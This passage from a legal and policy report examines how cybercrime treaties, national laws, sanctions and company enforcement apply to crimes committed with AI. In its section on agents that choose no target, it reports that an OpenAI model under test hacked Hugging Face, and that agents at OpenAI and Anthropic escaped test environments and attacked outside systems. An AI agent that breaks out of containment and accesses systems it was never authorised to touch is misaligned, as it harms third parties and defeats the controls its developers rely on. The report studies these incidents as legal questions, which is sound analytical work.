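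The same history contains the clearest evidence of sanctions failing. One of the renamed strains, Phoenix Locker, brought in a $40 million ransom, the largest on record at the time. Some of the gang's members later used LockBit's ransomware, so a victim could pay a sanctioned person without knowing it. Sanctions on individuals seem to slow a gang down while others can recognise it.

Governments have since sanctioned a wider range of targets. *EU and UK sanction Russia's entire cyber ecosystem* (Stan, 2026) describes the first joint EU and UK sanctions package, from July, which covers spies, criminals, politically motivated hackers and a front company that recruited hackers from universities. It is too early to measure the effect, but renaming a company that recruits openly is harder than renaming a piece of malware.

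### Freezing stolen cryptocurrency

Even when thieves stay in a safe haven, the money they steal often moves beyond its protection. Most cryptocurrency transactions appear in a public ledger, so investigators can follow the coins. Many exchanges, and the issuers of some coins, can then freeze the funds.

Freezing and seizing funds worked unusually well in the Binance case. By 23 November 2026, American authorities had helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That is about 46% of the $6.3 billion. North Korea stole about $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive reported that less than 4% of it was frozen.

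Much of the result came from acting quickly. The Secret Service says that it and its partners began freezing funds within minutes. On 2 November, blockchain experts already estimated the frozen amount at about $3 billion, so three more weeks of work added little or nothing to the total. Freezing the money doesn't return it, though. Prosecutors have asked a court for permanent forfeiture of $1.1 billion, and a judge must decide who has a valid claim to it.

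The thieves still got away with about $3.4 billion, more than twice the Bybit theft. The security firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets in the first days, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Several trading platforms said they were decentralised and couldn't block anyone. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, says this group quickly sells its stolen funds to Chinese launderers, who bear the risk of a freeze. If he is right, a freeze hurts North Korea mainly by making launderers pay less for the funds it steals next.

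### Hacking the hackers

Intelligence and military agencies can attack a gang's computers without the consent of the state where it operates. They do this to slow the gang down and make its members distrust their own systems. In October 2021, according to the Washington Post, US Cyber Command redirected traffic from REvil's website after a foreign government had broken into the gang's servers. One of the gang's leaders wrote that someone was looking for him, then went offline.

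Cyber Command had less success with the TrickBot botnet in the autumn of 2020. Microsoft also went to court to disrupt the network and said 94% of its servers were down by mid-October. The operators rebuilt it, and a year later TrickBot helped Emotet return. Military operations like Cyber Command's also aren't subject to most of the checks on police. No court in the target country approves them, the public rarely learns what went wrong, and each one makes it harder to object when another state does the same.

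### Scattered Spider and the importance of location

Scattered Spider is a loose group of mostly young English speakers who trick company help desks into letting them in. Their attacks were as damaging as those of many Russian gangs, but many members of Scattered Spider lived in Britain and the United States. Two of them, Thalha Jubair and Owen Flowers, broke into Transport for London's systems in August 2024. They pleaded guilty in June 2026 (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*). In July a London court sentenced each of them to five and a half years, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *To briter dømt for ett av Storbritannias største datainnbrudd noensinne*, which puts the cost of the attack at £25 million.

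Spanish police arrested their associate Tyler Buchanan, from Dundee, at Palma airport in June 2024 while he was travelling, Martin (2026) reports in *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*. An American court sentenced him to six years in November 2026.

Ransomware gangs allow a closer comparison, because members of the same gang have lived on both sides of the line.

| Gang | Found outside Russia | Living in Russia |
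|---|---|---|
| REvil | Yaroslav Vasinskyi, arrested in Poland: 13 years and 7 months in an American prison | Eight men convicted in Russia: six years at most, and four went free at sentencing |
| Conti | Oleksii Lytvynenko, arrested in Ireland: four years in an American prison | Vitaly Kovalev: sanctioned by Britain and the United States in 2023 |
| LockBit | Rostislav Panev, arrested in Israel: extradited to the United States in 2025 | Dmitry Khoroshev: charged and sanctioned, with a reward of up to $10 million |

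*Ukrainian Conti Ransomware Member Gets 4 Years in US Prison* (Ahmed, 2026) covers the Lytvynenko case. The men in the table had different roles, so the sentences aren't strictly comparable. But Kovalev and Khoroshev are the most senior of them, and neither has faced an American court.

Arrests didn't immediately stop Scattered Spider. The group hit Marks & Spencer in April 2025, after American prosecutors had charged Buchanan and four others. Krebs (2025) reported in *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* that British police arrested four more suspects, aged 17 to 20, in July. Google's security unit Mandiant then saw no new break-ins it could attribute to the group, but within weeks hackers apparently linked to Scattered Spider were extorting companies under a new name.

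### How much cybercrime leads to an arrest?

The best-known estimate is that 0.3% of reported cybercrime in the United States leads to an arrest. It comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 paper by the American think tank Third Way, which compared arrests with the about 299,000 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2016. The paper added that the true rate might be nearer 0.05%, because most victims don't report the crime. The World Economic Forum later repeated the lower figure as the likelihood of "detection and prosecution", but the original estimate was about arrests, and the share that ends in prosecution should be lower still.

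The estimate is rough. One offender can have thousands of victims, so three arrests per 1,000 complaints can account for many more than three crimes. If each person arrested had committed 50 of the reported crimes, those arrests would account for 15% of the complaints. Fifty crimes per person is plausible, since American prosecutors link Jubair and his associates to 120 break-ins. Local police may also record an online scam as ordinary fraud, which would leave some arrests out of the count.

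The data are also ten years old. Complaints to the FBI reached about 860,000 in 2024, so arrests would have had to nearly triple to keep the rate at 0.3%. The true rate could be several times Third Way's estimate and still be very low. Third Way's figure also averages offenders in London and Moscow, whose chances of arrest are very different.

### What a safe haven means for AI misuse

A safe haven protects suspects from arrest whatever tools they use. The FBI blames North Korea for FaceStealer, a scheme that used hijacked messaging accounts and deepfake videos (AI-made imitations of real people) to steal $400 million in 18 months, according to the Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). The United States seized cloud infrastructure behind the scheme, but the scheme's use of AI gave U.S. authorities no new way to arrest anyone in Pyongyang.

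When police cannot arrest an offender, what else they can reach depends on how he uses the model. If he uses a hosted model or rented computers, they may be able to reach an account or a server in a cooperative country. If he runs downloaded weights on his own machine in Russia or North Korea, the machine is also out of reach, leaving only his money, his travel and any helpers abroad.

In most cases of AI misuse, though, no state will be protecting the suspect. The suspected attacker in Addis Ababa lives in a country that has no extradition treaty with the United States but has had its own computer crime law since 2016. Whether he faces trial depends mostly on whether Ethiopian police have the evidence, skills and time to take the case.

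AI may also make safe havens more valuable to criminals by reducing their need for helpers in other countries. A model can write fluent English or imitate a face on a video call, work that might once have required an accomplice in the victim's country. But a gang still needs a person to receive a company laptop in Arizona, and police can arrest that person.

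## Does existing criminal law cover crimes committed with AI?

Existing criminal law covers most of what offenders do with AI, because most offences depend on what a person did and meant to do, whatever tool they used. Hacking, for example, is a crime with or without a model's help. But older offences don't cover some sexual images made with AI, and they may not cover a break-in by an AI agent that nobody told to break in. False political content is a separate matter, since many states have chosen not to make it a crime.

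Gaps like these can stop another country's investigation, because dual criminality lets a state refuse to help if its own law allows the conduct. The laws don't need to mention AI, though. Japan and Kenya can cooperate on an AI-assisted hacking case as long as both countries punish breaking into computers.

### What the treaties cover

The table compares the offences in the two cybercrime treaties, using the texts that the Council of Europe set side by side.

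| Conduct | Budapest Convention | UN Convention | National law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted hacking | Crime | Crime | A crime in nearly every state |
| AI-written fraud | Crime if the offender manipulates data or a computer; less clear if he deceives a person | Crime, including deceiving a person | A crime everywhere, usually under older fraud laws |
| AI-made sexual images of children | Crime, but states may exclude realistic images | Crime, but states may exclude children who don't exist | Varies for children who don't exist |
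| AI-made sexual images of adults | No offence | Probably no offence | A crime in a growing number of states |
| False political content | No offence | No offence | A crime in some states, under very different rules |

Hacking is the simplest case, because the Budapest Convention and the UN convention both require states to criminalise illegal access. Their wording on this offence is almost the same, so the criticism, reported by Lawfare, that the draft UN offences had no meaningful intent requirement seems overstated. Both treaties let states decide whether the offence requires a dishonest purpose. In a state that doesn't require one, a person who breaks into a hospital's system only to warn the hospital commits an offence, whether or not they use AI.

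The fraud offence in the Budapest Convention fits a thief who alters a bank's records better than one who uses an AI model to write messages for a romance scam. The UN Convention, without mentioning AI, expands the offence to include deceiving a person through a computer system, which plainly covers the scam. The older wording did little harm, because ordinary fraud laws already punish lying to people for money.

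### Sexual images made with AI

In June 2026, the committees for the Budapest Convention and the Council of Europe's treaty on child sexual abuse issued a joint statement on AI-made abuse images. They declared that the offences in both treaties are technology-neutral and apply however someone makes the material, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026). They are right about the wording, but the statement can't bind a state that has used its right to opt out. The Budapest Convention lets states exclude "realistic images", a category that includes altered photographs. The UN Convention lets states exclude only images of children who don't exist, so an AI-altered photograph of a real child would still be a crime.

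American law has had difficulty covering sexual images of invented children. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on them as too broad, and Congress responded with a narrower law on obscene images. In 2024 prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man under that law with making such images using Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. Instagram had reported him for allegedly sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home on free-speech grounds, but let the charges of producing and distributing them stand. The government appealed the dismissal.

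The UN Convention makes it a crime to share an intimate image of an adult without consent, but the offence probably doesn't cover most deepfakes. The Convention defines an intimate image as a "visual recording" that was private when it was made, and a deepfake doesn't record anything that happened. A court could stretch the definition, perhaps where the deepfake started as a private photograph.

National laws have changed faster. *Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and Crime* (Peralta, Velasco and Cassuto, 2025), written for an EU-funded programme against organised crime in Latin America, surveys several of them. The penalties in these laws matter because the UN Convention lets countries request evidence of crimes outside its own list only if those crimes are punishable by four or more years in prison.

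| Law | Conduct | Maximum prison term | Meets the four-year threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Making or editing sexual deepfakes | 7 years | Yes |
| South Korea | Possessing them | 3 years | No |
| Mexico | Sharing them | 6 years, or more in aggravated cases | Yes |
| Britain | Creating or sharing them | 2 years | No |
| United States | Publishing them | 2 years if the victim is an adult | No |

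Britain and the United States could therefore struggle to use the UN Convention to obtain evidence about a deepfake of an adult. The Budapest Convention has no such threshold, so Britain would find it easier to obtain evidence from another member of that convention. But that member could still refuse some requests if its own law allowed the conduct.

Whether a law punishes creation or sharing also affects enforcement. Sharing usually leaves a record at a website or messaging service, however the offender accessed the model. Creation usually leaves such a record only if the offender used a hosted model. If he downloaded the weights, police need the disk he used, whether he rented or owned it. The EU has also targeted the tools by banning "nudification" apps.

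### False political content

Neither treaty has an offence of spreading false information, although an optional protocol to the Budapest Convention covers racist and xenophobic material. A political deepfake can still break other laws, such as those against defamation, fraud or misleading voters about how to vote.

A prosecution can fail even when the facts are clear. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in a primary election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. A jury acquitted him of every criminal charge in June 2025, but the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, had already fined him $6 million.

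Cooperation is even harder when the victim is a government. In such cases, dual criminality, the requirement that an act be a crime in both countries, protects people such as the maker of an AI satire of a foreign president. That protection is easy to forget when the same requirement delays the pursuit of a fraudster.

### The misuse-of-devices offence

The misuse-of-devices offence covers making, selling or holding tools meant for computer crime. It is the treaty offence most likely to apply to someone who supplies a criminal AI model, but prosecutors have to prove several things.

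Prosecutors must first show that the tool is a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, or damaging data or computer systems. The Budapest drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise, and wrote in their explanatory report that they expected it to exclude most tools that also have legitimate uses. Fraud and sexual images aren't among these purposes, so a model adapted only to write scam messages falls outside the offence. The offence also covers stolen passwords.

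The suspect must have made, sold, imported, distributed or possessed the tool, or made it available in some other way. The UN Convention also covers obtaining it. The Budapest Convention lets a state criminalise possession only when the suspect has more than one item.

Both treaties also require the suspect to have intended that someone would use the tool for one of the listed crimes. It isn't enough to suspect that a few strangers might misuse it. Both exempt tools that people supply or hold for other purposes, such as authorised testing of a computer system.

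States can opt out of all of this offence except the ban on selling or distributing passwords and similar login data. Two states can therefore belong to the same treaty while only one punishes the sale of a hacking program.

| | General open-weight model | Model tuned and sold for hacking | Version with safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primarily for a listed crime? | No | Yes | Usually doubtful |
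| Intent that someone commit such a crime? | Not normally | Yes, if the advertising or sales messages show it | Depends on the publisher |
| Exempt as authorised testing? | No need for the exemption | Only if the seller really supplies testers | Possibly |
| Likely result | No offence | Offence, unless the state has opted out | Usually no offence without more evidence |

A company that publishes a general model for translation, programming and research doesn't commit this offence, even if it expects some misuse. A criminal who downloads the model to plan an attack doesn't commit it either, because the model isn't primarily a hacking tool. Prosecutors would have to charge him with the attack itself, or with attempt or conspiracy if his actions met the requirements for either.

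Xanthorox, the AI system offered on darknet forums, is a much better fit. An advertisement that promises break-ins is evidence of the tool's purpose and the seller's intent. Sellers will say they made the tool for security testers, but that defence has limits. Taylor Huddleston, an American programmer, described his program NanoCore as a cheap way to manage computers remotely, yet he sold it on a forum popular with hackers. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, and he was later sentenced to 33 months in prison. His plea meant no jury had to decide what NanoCore was primarily for.

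Publishing a version of an open-weight model with its safeguards removed is a harder case. The publisher has adapted the model, but people want unrestricted models for fiction, medical questions and security research as well as for crime. Posting it on a model hub with a note about research is probably not an offence under the treaties, but posting the same file on a criminal forum, with advice on which companies to attack, probably is. Police therefore can't tell from the file alone whether the publisher has committed an offence.

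National laws can go further than the treaties. In Britain it is an offence to supply a hacking tool believing that someone is likely to use it for computer crime, even if the supplier doesn't want that to happen. This could cover a publisher who keeps uploading tools after reading admiring messages from hackers. German law is closer to the treaties. The Constitutional Court held in 2009 that someone must have developed or modified a program for use in crime, and that being suitable for it isn't enough. The British rule would catch more careless publishers, but it would also give researchers more reason to worry about how strangers use their work.

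### When no person chose the target

A person can be guilty of hacking without choosing each victim. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American student, released a program that spread by itself through thousands of computers. He said he hadn't meant to cause damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. A person who tells an AI agent to break into any company it can would be in much the same position.

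But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers. An AI agent may break into a computer while doing a task that doesn't require it. In 2026, an OpenAI model being tested hacked Hugging Face, which runs the best-known model hub. As far as anyone has disclosed, no person chose Hugging Face as the target.

The model gained access to Hugging Face's systems without the right to do so. Only Hugging Face could authorise an attack on them, since OpenAI's authority to approve tests covered only its own systems. The difficulty is intent, because a model isn't a person in criminal law and prosecutors would need to show that someone at OpenAI intended the access.

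The Budapest Convention leaves the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law. In Germany, a person can act intentionally by recognising that a result is possible and accepting it. A tester who saw a model repeatedly attack outside systems and carried on might meet that standard, but one who reasonably trusted the barriers around the test would not.

Charging the company raises the same problem. The Budapest Convention makes a company liable when one of its leaders commits an offence for its benefit, or when poor supervision lets a person under its authority do so. The UN Convention refers to a company's participation in an offence. Both rules require an offence, and there may not have been one if no human intended the access. States can pass stricter laws, but neither treaty requires them to.

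Ordinary criminals may also claim that an agent chose the target by itself. A hosted model's records may disprove this. If the suspect ran a downloaded model and deleted his instructions, prosecutors can still use what he did afterwards as evidence. Someone who sells the stolen data or demands a ransom will have trouble persuading a court that the break-in was an accident.

### Criminal law, regulation or a lawsuit?

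Regulators don't have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December 2026, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

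The case may not be easy, because some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act, The Next Web reported in October. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, but not in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it ran a laboratory test that went wrong. The Commission could reply that an attack on another company's computers is no longer confined to a laboratory. If the lawyers are right, the EU has a gap in its regulation, and a new criminal offence would be a poor way to fill it.

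A lawsuit could compensate the victim. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and caused a loss. Courts in many countries limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion. The EU's new product-liability rules, which are due to apply from 9 December, cover software but compensate only individuals, so they wouldn't help Hugging Face.

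Regulation seems the best fit for a company that loses control of a test. Regulators can require stronger barriers before the next test, while a criminal trial would take years to examine what individual employees knew. Prosecution still makes sense if managers knew a model was attacking outsiders and let it continue, or if they lied to investigators.

Regulation does much less about a person who runs a downloaded agent at home. No regulator supervises the person's tests, and a victim who sues may find the person has no money. A new offence of recklessly letting an agent break into computers could help. British law already punishes reckless damage to computers, but only if the person knew the act was unauthorised, which may not be true of someone who gave the agent a lawful task. Prosecutors should have to prove that the person knew about the risk and ignored it. Otherwise the offence could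 criminalise people who misunderstood their software.

### The protocol talks in Vienna

A protocol to the UN Convention could add AI offences. Talks on it run from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026). The Global Initiative, a research group that studies organised crime, reported that states would have to agree the unfinished rules of procedure before discussing a protocol, so the first days may go on procedure. The convention also needs 60 parties before they can consider adopting a protocol (Antipov, *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН*, 2026), and it has three. An AI offence would therefore be years from taking effect even if every delegation supported it.

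China wants to criminalise the intentional spread of false information using AI, according to Anjum and Abdalla. Under its proposals, firms could also be liable for supplying advertising, technical support or payment services if they knew or "should have known" that criminals were using them. That is a much lower standard than the intent required for the offence of misuse of devices. A firm that rents out computers might respond by monitoring its customers more closely or turning some away.

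Russia's draft includes the criminal use of AI in a much longer list. In November a Foreign Ministry official, Grigory Lukyantsev, said Russia aimed to cover the use of AI for unlawful purposes. He also warned that people could manipulate chatbots' answers to promote favourable interpretations of events, according to РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), a Russian legal news report. He didn't call this a crime, but a government that sees it as a danger could treat it as an unlawful purpose. The draft would also extend electronic surveillance and undercover work online.

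Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States considers the talks premature and wants states to decide whether they need a protocol before they discuss its contents. The European Union and its members are among the governments that want proof of need first, and they ask for any new offence to be clearly defined, narrow and specific to computers. Norway objects to offences where technology doesn't materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct. New Zealand argues that a new technology does not in itself justify new treaty duties.

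Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador are between these positions, supporting the talks but wanting limits. Brazil has raised technology-enabled violence against women and children, but has warned against offences that lack broad agreement. The *GNI Submission to the European Union's call for evidence*, from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, investors, academics and campaign groups, proposes using the negotiations to strengthen human-rights protections instead of adding crimes.

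The demand for proof is reasonable, and researchers could help meet it. Marotta and Madnick (2025), in *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI*, set out to test the convention against more than 70 documented incidents from 2023 to 2025. Police forces could also review the cases they had to drop and report which ones failed because the conduct was legal. A case that failed because a log had disappeared would not show a need for a new offence, because creating one would not recover the log.

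### Technology-neutral law or new AI offences?

The main argument for technology-neutral law is that it lasts. The Budapest Convention predates modern AI models, but its definition of illegal access still works. An AI-specific offence would need a definition of AI, which could soon become outdated. Russian prosecutors want to add such definitions to the UN Convention, according to РАПСИ's *Генпрокуратура предложила расширить в конвенции ООН перечень киберпреступлений* (2026).

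If the use of AI is part of an offence, prosecutors also have to prove that the suspect used it. That may be impossible without a hosted model's records, since a fake video doesn't always show how it was made. The offence would then be easiest to prove against people who used the most closely monitored models.

Peralta and colleagues argue that new laws are needed because AI lets criminals reach more victims with less risk of detection, and because national laws have developed slowly and inconsistently. They propose a model law, which governments can copy or adapt without joining a treaty. It could bring national laws closer together much sooner than a protocol could. It could also help meet dual criminality requirements if governments adopted similar versions.

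Another approach is to impose heavier sentences when criminals use AI, as Peru did in 2025 for crimes including fraud, defamation and child sexual abuse material. But if the worry is that AI increases the number of victims, judges could give longer sentences for more victims, whether or not AI was used. That would treat a gang that uses a model the same as one that forces hundreds of people to type scam messages.

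The risk to free expression is greatest with false information, because someone has to decide what is false. A court can check whether a hacker had permission to enter a server far more easily than it can check a claim about a war or an election, especially when the government controls the evidence. CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* warns that national definitions of extremism and unlawful speech differ so much that a treaty covering these offenses could invite political misuse.

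A draft Chinese cybercrime law would require telecoms, internet and banking companies to monitor users and report problems such as AI-generated "rumors" to the police, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). It would also let police bar people from basic services such as SIM cards. If a protocol made false information an international offence, China could ask other parties to the protocol to help identify the author of a rumour, and they could no longer refuse on the ground that spreading it was legal in their own countries. China also sought a false-information offence during the talks on the main convention. Britain's position then was that the treaty's offences should not undermine freedom of expression, The Record reported.

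Some false content deserves punishment. Someone who uses a cloned voice to tell people their polling station has closed can stop them from voting, and a court can easily check whether the station was open. National election laws can ban that kind of lie whether or not it involves AI. A general offence of spreading false information with AI would cover far more speech, but not the same lie told by a human impersonator without AI.

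The case for a new treaty rule is much stronger for sexual deepfakes of adults. The harm is serious, several countries already punish the conduct, and the UN Convention's definition probably doesn't cover these images. Negotiators could fix this by extending "visual recording" to include realistic images that falsely show an identifiable person, with an exception for consent. The change wouldn't need to mention AI, and it would also cover images made by hand.

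## How well does enforcement work when the AI model runs on a company's servers?

When a company runs the model, enforcement is good at cutting off offenders' access but much worse at catching them. The company can close an account as soon as it finds a breach of its rules, without proving a crime or waiting for a foreign government. But in the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, the companies announced account closures, a website seizure and tips to the authorities, but no arrests.

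### From detection to a police request

If the man in Kenya who attacked the Japanese retailer had planned the break-in with a hosted model, the company running the model would have his prompts as well as his account, payment and connection records. Prompts are unusually good evidence because they can show what he intended, while a hosting firm's bill shows only that he rented a machine.

The case would probably begin when software flags a conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan what users write and how they behave, and trained staff who read the flagged conversations in context. If the staff find a serious enough breach, OpenAI closes the account, looks for the user's other accounts and tries to prevent new ones. The user can appeal.

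Closing the account doesn't secure the evidence. If the Japanese police learn which company he used, they should first ask it to preserve his data. OpenAI (2026) accepts preservation requests on the usual American terms of 90 days with one renewal. To get the prompts themselves, the police would normally need to make a request for mutual legal assistance (MLA), although OpenAI sometimes answers a foreign order directly where American law allows it.

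OpenAI also tells users about a government demand before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. That protects people from secret investigations, but if police forget to get a secrecy order, the notice may alert their suspect.

### How long the records last

Many customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect API abuse, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for its API. Anthropic keeps chats saved in its consumer products until the user deletes them, then removes them from its storage within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my data?*.

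Both companies can keep data longer to deal with misuse. If Anthropic's software flags a conversation as a violation, the company may store the conversation for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven.

Thirty days is very short for a criminal investigation. In the earlier example of a log that lasted 90 days, the police needed 30 days just to work out which company held it. At about that point, a company would be deleting an API log unless it had already flagged the conversation. So the police are most likely to find nothing in the cases the company missed.

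Some business customers have agreements that the company will not store their prompts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across such a customer's requests but shows OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of any problem it finds. Police who wanted the prompts would have to ask the customer, who might not have them either. OpenAI approves these customers individually, so a criminal would have trouble becoming one, but he could steal a customer's access key. Axios reports that some of the hackers Cisco studied appeared to be using companies' compromised AI accounts.

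### How many requests do AI companies receive?

The table combines OpenAI's half-yearly reports, the latest totals in its *Trust & transparency*, and a report from Anthropic. Account data include names, email addresses and payment details. Content means prompts, answers and files.

| Company and period | Requests for account data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
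| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months, but that is still far fewer than the 303,289 that EU authorities alone sent to eight large internet companies in 2024. Police may not yet think to ask AI companies for evidence, or may not know that a suspect used AI.

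Government requests for user data often succeed once they reach the companies. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 requests for account data. Anthropic provided data for both of its content requests but for only 7 of the other 20. It also received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts. These totals exclude American national-security demands and aren't broken down by country, so they don't show how often requests from foreign police succeed.

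### When companies go to the police first

American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 such reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for them. Anthropic made 15,079, of which 84% came from matching files against a list of known images. No comparable list exists for hacking, because a criminal's request for help may be identical to a security tester's.

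For most other crimes, the company decides whether to tell anyone. OpenAI's rule is to notify police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In June 2025 it closed the account of a Canadian user whose conversations its software had flagged for possible violence, but it didn't contact the police. Canadian police alleged that eight months later the user, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

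O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that staff had not seen credible and imminent planning at the time. OpenAI found the killer's second account after the killer's name became public. The company has since made its reporting criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that the first account would be reported under the new criteria. OpenAI also agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

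The shooting wasn't a computer crime, but it shows how much can depend on a private company's threshold for contacting police in another country. A man who steals a retailer's customer records probably wouldn't meet a threshold set for violence. AI companies do pass on intelligence about hackers, but they have more freedom to decide when and to whom.

### Does the EU's ten-day order cover chatbots?

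The e-Evidence Regulation, the law behind the ten-day order, doesn't list AI models among the services it covers. It covers telecoms, domain-name services, online services that let users communicate with each other, and online services that store or process data for users. Services of the last kind are covered only if storage is a defining part of the service. The regulation's preamble excludes services such as online accounting, where storage is incidental.

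There is a good argument that the regulation covers a chatbot with saved conversations, since users go back to old chats and upload files to them. The company could reply that storage is incidental because people use the chatbot to get answers. The argument is weaker for an API that only takes a request and returns an answer, because the company keeps the log to detect abuse, not as a service to the customer. But OpenAI's API can also store files and conversations until the customer deletes them, so the regulation could cover some of a customer's data and not the rest.

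The companies' reports under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, are weak evidence here. OpenAI reports under the act's rules for intermediary services, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Anthropic services that fall within the act. The act uses different definitions, but it also seems to require a decision feature by feature.

The answer matters most for requests to Ireland, where the OpenAI company that serves European users is based. A German prosecutor who can't use the new order there may have to use mutual legal assistance instead. OpenAI's law enforcement policy, which took effect before the regulation applied, generally directs non-Irish authorities to go through government channels. A court will probably have to decide when the order can be used.

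### Storm-2139 and the use of a civil court

Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how much a company can do without the police. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a business in which some members wrote tools for misusing AI services, others sold them with access to stolen customer accounts, and buyers used them to make sexual images, including images of celebrities who had not consented.

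In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court. It relied partly on a law against interfering with other people's property, and asked for damages and an order that they stop (Microsoft, 2025). The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. When the case became public in January, some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, while others posted the lawyers' personal details online.

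By the end of February, Microsoft had named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer suspects to American and foreign police but announced no arrests.

The sequence took about two months, much less than the ten-month average for mutual legal assistance. The lawsuit needed no foreign government's approval because the accounts, the company and the court were all in the United States. But an American judgment has almost no effect on a person in Iran with no property abroad. Microsoft also says the seizure was a powerful deterrent to the group's members, citing their panic in the weeks that followed. It doesn't report how much misuse occurred before and after the seizure, so it is unclear whether the group's customers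 stopped or found another seller.

### Influence campaigns run on ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one run from Russia and one from Iran. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, who thinks this shortcut helped get them caught.

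The reports gave OpenAI an unusual inside view of the campaign. The operators described impersonating an education authority in Peru to get schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. At least one school held such an event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to the news. In other reports, the operators took credit for events they hadn't caused, so investigators can't assume a suspect's own records are accurate.

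*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI could not identify who was behind it, but linked the Russian campaign to an organisation reported to have succeeded the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of Wagner. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared information on both campaigns with the authorities.

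The operators lost their accounts, but much of their work stayed online. The Iranian campaign had been publishing for more than a year when OpenAI exposed it, and NPR found that one fake author's posts were still up on an American site. Arrests are the wrong measure of success here because many states don't punish false political content, and neither Russia nor Iran is likely to hand over people who spread its propaganda.

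### The criminal cases in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's cases are closer to ordinary cybercrime. In 2025 criminals used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations in a month, according to ASIS International. That September, Anthropic detected a campaign in which a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state tried to break into about thirty targets and succeeded in a few cases. Early in 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts involved in attacks on several Mexican government agencies, according to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*.

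The September 2026 threat report covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One French-speaking operator used ten rented computers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. The AI model ran on a company's servers, and the rented computers did only the searching. In one of the group's thefts, the affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

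The French-speaking operator left good leads when he exposed the address of one of his servers and registered a web domain that imitated the French national police. A company can give leads like these to investigators in several countries at once, without waiting for a request.

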